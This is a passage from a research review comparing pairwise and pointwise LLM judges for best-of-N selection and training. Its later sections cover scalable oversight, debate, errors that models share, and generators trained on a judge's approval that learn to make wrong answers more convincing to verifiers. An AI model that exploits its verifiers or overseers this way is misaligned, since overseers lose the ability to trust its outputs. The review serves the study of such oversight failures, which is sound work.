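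They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several outputs for the same prompt, each output receives a reward, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The pairwise judge receives a reward of 1 for naming the better reply. The pointwise judge scores each reply separately from 0 to 10, with one decimal place allowed, and receives a reward of 1 if it gives the better reply the higher score.

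The table shows the results on PPE Correctness, a set of reply pairs from benchmarks with checkable answers. For the pairwise judge, a strict success requires naming the right reply in both orders. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives half credit when the verdict changes with the order or the scores tie.

| Judge | Strict accuracy | Flips or ties | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
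| Pairwise, 8B | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| Pointwise, 8B | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| Pairwise, 70B | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.2% |
| Pointwise, 70B | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

The pointwise judge does better under the strict measure, as Whitehouse and colleagues conclude, but its lead disappears under half credit. Each method takes two calls per pair here.

The 8B pairwise judge in the table earned its reward only if it was right in both orders. Its verdicts flipped on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 36.8% for a judge trained on both orders without this requirement. Consistently right verdicts rose by 4.8 percentage points and consistently wrong ones by 3.3. Accuracy in a single order hardly changed, so the requirement mostly made the judge more consistent.

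With 32 judgements each, the two forms were still close. At 8B, the pairwise judge was right on 61.9% of pairs and the pointwise judge on 60.7%. At 70B, the figures were 73.7% and 74.8%. The 74.8% is doubtful because the printed scores for the five parts of the benchmark average 77.8%, but the pointwise judge leads either way. On the whole benchmark, which also includes human preferences, the pairwise judge led by less than a point at both sizes.

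If the two forms judge equally well after training, selection takes less compute with the pointwise form. It needs fewer calls, and the pointwise judges generated 300 to 400 tokens per call during training, compared with about 500 for the pairwise judges. However, these results come from pairs, and the study did not test selection from larger pools.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained pairwise judges to write two scores, either instead of a verdict or along with one. Accuracy on PPE Correctness was between 59.2% and 59.7% whether the judge wrote a verdict, scores or both. Training a pairwise judge to give scores therefore seems to have little effect on its accuracy.

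Several later papers also train pointwise judges on preferences. *IRPM* samples several critiques and scores for each reply and rewards each score according to how it compares with the other reply's scores. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) similarly compares each score with the other reply's average score, and alternates between training the judge and training a model that writes the grading criteria. *Think Before You Score* (2026) adds preference pairs when training a pointwise model to judge generated images. It scores images separately because reinforcement learning needs a reward for every output in a group, and comparing all pairs would take many more calls.

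*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) combines more tasks by training one evaluator for five of them, including rating a single reply, checking an answer with or without a reference, and finding the wrong step in a solution.

A trained pointwise judge can also select well. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), one such judge chose among 16 replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two tests of instruction following. It scored 85.1 and 60.3, beating the strongest alternative by 3.7 and 5.1 points. Models trained on its preferences also did better than models trained on those of two pairwise judges. The judge uses tools to gather evidence, so these results don't isolate the effect of scoring replies separately.

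### A trained knockout judge

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read two solutions to a mathematics problem and label each one correct or incorrect. For training data, they used Gemini 1.5 Flash to run 343,000 knockout tournaments among solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. The tournaments produced 2.2 million comparisons, of which 1.3 million had both labels right. They kept the 432,000 of these that also followed the instructions.

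The trained judge also works in a knockout, with some changes to the usual rules:

1. The system groups solutions by final answer and pairs only solutions with different answers.
2. If the judge labels one solution correct and the other incorrect, the correct one advances.
3. If it labels both correct, one advances at random.
4. If it labels both incorrect, both are out.

The last rule could eliminate every candidate, and the published algorithm doesn't specify what the system returns in that case.

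The table averages accuracy over three generators and pools of 16, 32 and 64 solutions.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight other reward models | 66.3% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.4% | 32.8% |
| PairJudge RM with knockout | 73.0% | 33.9% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the gains over the reward models, 6.7 and 3.9 points, but the gains over majority vote are only 3.6 and 1.1. The knockout also benefits from agreement among solutions, as a vote does, since an answer shared by 40 of 64 solutions enters it 40 times.

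Reading two solutions together is not enough to make a model a good judge. One of the eight other reward models also takes solutions in pairs, but it outputs scores without reasoning. It averaged 62.4% on MATH-500, the lowest of the eight.

The researchers also trained a pointwise judge on the same problems and solutions. Averaged over the two benchmarks, it labelled 62.3% of test solutions correctly, and the pairwise judge labelled 67.3% correctly. But the pairwise judge had an advantage, because the two solutions in every test pair had different answers and so could not both be right. Both judges' accuracy is also unimpressive. On Olympiad Bench, the pairwise judge was right 64.2% of the time and the pointwise judge 56.9%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote the test solutions, is right on 35.7% of that benchmark's problems per attempt, so if the test solutions were typical, a judge that rejected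 all of them would have been right about 64% of the time.

The pairwise judge again did better at selection on MATH-500. Selecting by the pointwise judge's soft scores did worse than a majority vote, probably because the scores were so extreme. Two nearly identical correct solutions to a hexagon problem received scores of 0.0006 and 0.9999. *RRC* (2026) reports similarly extreme scores from another trained pointwise judge that reasons before its verdict. Averaging several judgements, as Zhang and colleagues did, should reduce this problem.

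### One model that writes and judges

Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a single model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both to write programs and to compare them, a method they call V1-PairRL. The training set has 24,000 programming problems with tests. For each problem, the model writes four programs, the tests label them, and the model then judges pairs of them in four verification calls.

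A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. For a judgement, let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the model's ratings of the two programs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be their labels (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). The reward is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbf{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

A rating gets no reward unless it is within 0.2 of the label. If the model rates a correct program 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.1, its reward is 0.9. If it rates the incorrect one 0.3 instead, its reward is only 0.45, even though it still rates the correct program higher. The prompt is pairwise, but the reward depends on a separate label for each program, the opposite of the pointwise judge in *J1*.

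The tolerance is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call the safe bet collapse, in which the model rates everything near 0.5. They explain the collapse as a way to avoid being very wrong. But even without the tolerance, a rating of 0.5 never earns more on average than committing to the more likely verdict. If a program has a probability $p$ of being correct, a rating of 1 earns $p$ on average, a rating of 0 earns $1-p$, and a rating of 0.5 always earns 0.5. At $p = 0.6$, a rating of 1 earns only 0.1 more than a rating of 0.5, and a model that is still poor at judging may not learn from such a small and noisy difference. With the tolerance, a rating of 0.5 earns nothing, so the difference is 0.6.

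This reward makes 1 the best rating whether $p$ is 0.6 or 0.99, so it doesn't train the model to express doubt. Many candidates could then share the top rating, which is the saturation that weakened the untrained pointwise verifier.

The other collapse is the empty solution loop. If the verifier trains on pairs of incorrect programs, the model can drift into writing empty programs, which are easy to reject, so the verifier receives the full reward. That reward applies only to the model's output as verifier, so it presumably affects the generator through the weights that both roles share. Singh and colleagues prevent the loop by using only pairs with at least one correct program. The verifier therefore never trains on two wrong programs together, and its ratings may be a poor guide to whether every program in a pool is wrong.

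The researchers compared this model with a pointwise version, which has the same base model, training problems and tolerance but rates one program at a time. They also trained a third model only to write programs, with eight attempts per problem instead of four.

| Lead of V1-PairRL, in points | LiveCodeBench-v5 | LiveCodeBench-v6 | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the pointwise twin, after selection from 16 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
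| Over generation-only training, Pass@1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 8.7 |

On LiveCodeBench-v5, V1-PairRL solved 53.9% of the problems and the twin 47.4%. Over the three sets, the lead is about 39 problems out of 575, which is unlikely to be chance in the test itself. But the two models differed in more than the form of their verification training:

- V1-PairRL selected with the V1-Infer tournament and 32 comparisons, so it read each program four times on average. The twin rated each program once and returned the one with the highest rating.
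- Each model selected from its own programs, and V1-PairRL wrote better ones. Its Pass@1 on CodeContests was about six points higher than the twin's, which could account for most of the 7.3.

The test would have been fairer if it had averaged four ratings per program from the twin. Before any training, pairwise comparison had already beaten separate ratings with the same base model on LiveCodeBench-v5 and CodeContests.

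The effect on generation may be the more important result. V1-PairRL wrote better programs than the generation-only model, even though it made half as many attempts per problem during training. Singh and colleagues suggest that learning to verify also improves how well a model checks its work as it reasons. Part of the gap could be due to the token limit, because training made all the models reason for longer and the generation-only model hit the limit especially often. The researchers let cut-off answers continue for another 2,000 tokens to reduce this problem.

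When both models selected with V1-Infer, V1-PairRL led the generation-only model by 3.6 points on one of the LiveCodeBench sets. Most of that lead was already present in Pass@1, so better judgement may have added only about a point. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Singh and colleagues report gains of 3.8 to 10 points over both alternatives, now on mathematics and tasks without checkable answers as well as code.

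The model also did better on all three sets when it learned to verify using its current programs rather than programs the base model had written before training. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports related evidence from models that work with images. Training a scorer on correct and wrong outputs from the generator it would serve improved selection but lowered the scorer's accuracy on a standard benchmark for reward models, so a team that chose its verifier by that benchmark would have picked the one that was worse at selection.

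### What training changed in a proof judge

Higher scores after training don't necessarily mean that a judge understands the material better. Mahdavi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3 on about 3,000 proofs from OPC, rewarding it for matching the human verdict. They then tested it on the 204 competition proofs and on solutions with a definite final answer, using the majority of five verdicts on each.

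| Prompt and training | Precision, proofs | Recall, proofs | F1, proofs | Precision, final answers | Recall, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, untrained | 22.9% | 99.96% | 37.2 | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Default, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 68.8 | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Strict, untrained | 57.6% | 87.1% | 69.3 | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Strict, trained | 49.7% | 95.8% | 65.4 | 66.3% | 22.7% |

With the default prompt, training raised F1 on proofs from 37.2 to 68.8. It also cut the difference in F1 between the two prompts from 32 points to 3. But precision on final answers rose by only about two points, which is within the noise.

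The trained judge with the default prompt scores close to the untrained judge with the strict prompt in every column. Training therefore had much the same effect as a sentence or two of stricter instructions, and it lowered F1 slightly when the judge already had those instructions. Mahdavi and colleagues also see the gain mainly as calibration. They suspect that the judge learned to spot the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, rather than to follow the mathematics better.

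The final-answer results fit that explanation. This set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the figures for the default prompt imply that training cut the acceptance of right answers from 67% to 17% and of wrong ones from 44% to 10%. With half credit for ties, the verdicts would order 62% of correct–incorrect pairs correctly before training and 53% after. Some of the new rejections may be justified, but these results don't indicate that the model became better at detecting errors.

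The training data may be part of the cause. A verifier can gain accuracy on OPC's test set through shortcuts based on the problem's topic and the generator's formatting, and the same is probably true of its training set. Mahdavi and colleagues point to a related result from Shi and Jin, whose final-answer verifier did worse when its training data included problems on which a generator's solutions were all correct or all incorrect. Taking correct and incorrect solutions to each problem from the same generator, as V1-PairRL does in its mixed pairs, removes both shortcuts.

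## What selection results say about models overseeing models

People ask models to check other models' work when there is too much to read, or when it is too hard for the available people to judge. Olympiad mathematics raises both problems. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark every step of 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The marking took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half per solution, while Gemini needed at most 15 minutes to write one.

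The hope that models can help with scalable oversight depends on judging an output being easier than producing it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from software, where confirming a bug takes less work than finding it. If the same holds for models, one model could supervise others of equal or greater ability. Best-of-N selection is a natural test of this, because choosing among a model's outputs beats taking a single output only if the verifier can tell better outputs from worse ones.

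### Is judging easier than producing?

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise what a text says on a given topic, state whether a summary has a flaw, and write a critique of it. To measure judgement, they sampled two answers to a question and kept the one the model rated less likely to be flawed. The kept answers were better than the model's average answer, both for summaries and for synthetic tasks such as addition, except where a model couldn't do the task at all.

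Another method selected outputs by critique, with a person or a program deciding whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was. For summaries, this worked less well than selecting by the model's own flaw score, and larger models did not close the gap. The models apparently detected flaws that they did not put into words, so a supervisor would have to trust those judgements without an explanation to check.

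Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had each model write several answers to a question, then choose the best after seeing them all in one prompt. The chosen answers were significantly better than randomly picked ones in only two of 56 experiments. Scoring each answer separately instead made little difference.

These selection results are only weak evidence that judging is no easier than producing. Choosing among sampled answers raised Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 44.0% to 46.2%. The increase was not statistically significant but could still be real. Even a good judge can add little if, for most questions, a model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong. Some results were clearly bad, though. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 37.1% to 20.2% when it chose among its own answers.

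Anjum concluded the opposite for a small reasoning model, but that model's selections were barely better than arbitrary ones, so the two studies' conclusions differ more than their data do.

In a broader test, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared open models on nine sets of problems. Its measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 60% of all answers and 75% of accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Better solvers did not gain more from checking themselves, because they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

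Models trained to reason gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If that explanation is right, the gain is small because generation already includes much of the judging, not because judging is hard for these models.

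More recent models are still somewhat better at verifying answers than at producing them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual grid puzzles. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but they were right 76% to 91% of the time when verifying answers. A model that accepted all its own answers would be right only as often as it solves the problems, so the higher figures reflect a real ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

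Both tasks let a verifier try a program or rule on examples. Factual questions give a verifier less to work through, and the evidence on them is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study that found no gap for Qwen-2 on such questions, but argues, based on tests of flagship models, that the gap does exist for facts.

### What a selection benchmark leaves out

Selection compares answers to the same question, so a verifier can't produce a gain by recognising which questions are hard. This is one reason Saunders and colleagues measured judgement this way. Selection can also test a verifier weaker than the generator, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among GPT-5.5's attempts on Terminal-Bench.

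A benchmark needs known answers, so it covers only problems that people or programs can already check. Good results on those problems may not carry over to problems that nobody can check. Saunders and colleagues point out that judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Their example is a plan to address climate change. Evaluating it raises complex economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

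The candidates are also unusually convenient because they usually come from a known generator that nobody has trained to satisfy this verifier. If a company trains a model on a verifier's approval, the model's outputs will change, and the benchmark results will apply to outputs the model no longer produces.

### Weak judges of stronger models

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models, including Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, as judges standing in for human supervisors. The study took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave the judge a right and a wrong answer to each question. In consultancy, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for one answer and the judge questioned it. In debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers.

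Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. When the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters had read, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with Gemma 7B as the judge. When the judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all.

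The most relevant test for oversight let the consultant choose its own side. It chose correctly on 84% of the questions that had no hidden text, and judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. A judge that always agreed with this consultant would be right 84% of the time but would catch none of its errors. In the corresponding version of debate, judges caught more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. In a related experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

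Elasky and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and a simpler task for the judge. The stronger model proposes an answer and defends it, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. In debate, the stronger model also acts as a critic that can agree or disagree with the answer. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro F1.

| Task | Stronger model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from the critic, in points |
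|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

In the first three rows, the critic labelled answers more accurately than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, the critic was no more accurate than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of checking it. In a review of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, 67% to 82% of those made without a critic showed independent checking, compared with 16% to 31% of those made with one. This explanation is based on five pairs of models, and Elasky and colleagues call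 it a hypothesis.

Where the critic helped, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so the critic could have labelled the answers about as well by itself. The reason to keep a weaker judge is that the stronger model may not be trustworthy. This experiment doesn't test that case, because the critic had no incentive to mislead. Elasky and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, in which every oversight method tested succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

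Without a critic, some weak judges accept most incorrect solutions as well as correct ones. *Hard2Verify* counts a solution as correct only if every step is correct. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy on whole solutions was 58.9%, where 50% is chance. That figure and the harmonic mean of its accuracies on correct and incorrect solutions, which Pandit and colleagues also report, imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and 80% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5 accepted wrong proofs in the earlier test, but its balanced accuracy here was 89.7%.

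Weak judges are not always this lenient. The small open model gpt-oss-20B reached 83.9% on the same solutions, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which had written some of them. Training a model to reason may matter more than its size when it judges solutions like these.

Formal checks can also make oversight depend less on the judge's ability. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested how well models detect deception by other models acting as agents. Ordinary model judges became substantially less accurate as the agents got larger. In the alternative method, a model extracts individual facts from the agent's record and a logic solver draws the conclusion. Its accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size, but the method requires rules that can be stated formally.

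### Errors that models share

A verifier can't catch a mistake that it would make itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how often two models give the same answer beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

Suppose that two models are each right on 80% of multiple-choice questions with four options. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.42. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

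Nine models then judged free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this correlation, because models that are often right resemble one another. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

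Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model was right less often on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% of the time, against 51% for Llama). Excluding a model from judging its own answers therefore doesn't remove its bias toward related models.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. If that continues, a second model will become less useful as a check just as errors become harder for people to find. The data are from early 2025 and cover multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for long proofs or agents' work.

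A verifier from a different model family still seems to be a better choice than the generator itself, as Lu and colleagues found. How much a stronger verifier helps depends on the task. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a model of the same size from another family detected errors on MMLU as well as a much stronger one did. On TriviaQA, where the verifier has to know the fact, stronger models did better.

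Adding judges helps less than one would expect from their separate error rates. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had three models judge programs written by Qwen3-1.7B. Individually, they accepted 44.5%, 60.0% and 25.7% of the wrong programs. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong program about 7% of the time, but they did so 16.4% of the time. Two of the judges were Qwen models, which probably accounts for part of the overlap.

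### Outputs optimised to please the verifier

In Zhou's main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance barely changed, so training on the judge's approval probably caused the rise.

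The wrong answers also became more convincing to models that had no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

Qwen3-14B's pairwise accuracy fell from 69% to 58% during training, even though Qwen3-14B itself did not change. These figures are calculated from its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, with half credit for ties. A team that measured its accuracy before training would have had an outdated figure afterwards. This kind of failure isn't inevitable. It appeared in three of five runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B.

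In a test on 128 questions, making Qwen3-4B write its own answer before judging another reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. But Zhou had deliberately weakened the generator by suppressing its reasoning, and the judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. In scalable oversight, the judge is usually weaker than the model it oversees. On harder programming problems, the same instruction helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

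Selection can widen the gap between approval and correctness without any training. When Qwen3-1.7B chose among its own programs, increasing the candidates from one to 16 raised the share of selected programs it approved from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

Selecting from more candidates doesn't always make the result worse. In Landesberg's model, a verifier captures the same share of the possible gain however many candidates there are, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) confirms this in a simulation with up to 4,096 candidates. The model assumes that the correlation between scores and quality holds even for the most extreme candidates, which can be false for real verifiers. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which optimisation kept raising a reward model's scores while true quality peaked and then fell.

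Weaker judges seem to fail sooner. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that, among judges from the same family, models learn to exploit the weaker ones faster, and it cites a similar result for judges weaker than the model in training. It also cites evidence that models can learn to exploit the more accurate mathematics verifiers.

### What the form of judgement changes

A model that compares two outputs picks a winner even if both are unacceptable, so a supervisor who sees only the result can't tell when neither was good enough. A model that judges each output separately can reject both, if its threshold for acceptance is sound.

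The case for pairwise judgement in oversight is that relative judgements can be reliable when absolute ones aren't. Developers commonly train chat models on people's choices between two replies, which people can make without a shared scale of quality. Comparison also cancels errors that affect both outputs equally, such as a judge's bias towards all outputs from a model similar to itself. Training can make progress without a quality threshold because it only requires knowing which outputs to make more likely.

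That last argument depends on the better output being good enough to reinforce. If a model is right 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, 64% of pairs contain two wrong answers. In those pairs, training reinforces whichever error looks better to the judge. Zhou's model trained on preference pairs, and its errors still became more convincing. However, the pairs came from separate verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge that read both answers would have done. Cancelling shared errors is also a drawback in oversight, because a flaw in both outputs may be exactly what the supervisor needs to know about.

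Absolute verdicts avoid this only if the verifier rejects enough bad work. If half the solutions were correct, about 45% of those accepted by a verifier with GPT-4.1's implied error rates on *Hard2Verify* would be wrong. A stricter threshold might help, but setting one requires labelled examples, which people can't provide for outputs they can't judge. Results from Iyengar and from Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that thresholds set on easier tasks or weaker generators may not transfer.

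A verifier can also give its reasons, so that a person doesn't have to rely on the verdict alone. Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in summaries, some of which other people had written to mislead. Readers found the intended flaw in 27% of the misleading summaries by themselves and in 45% when they could see a model's critiques. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged about the same share of the readers' objections to be valid in both cases (73% and 71%).

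Saunders and colleagues point out that a comparison takes a person several minutes and yields one bit of information. A critique identifies a specific flaw that the person can look for, but the person still has to judge whether the criticism is right. They warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a sound critique of a bad one.
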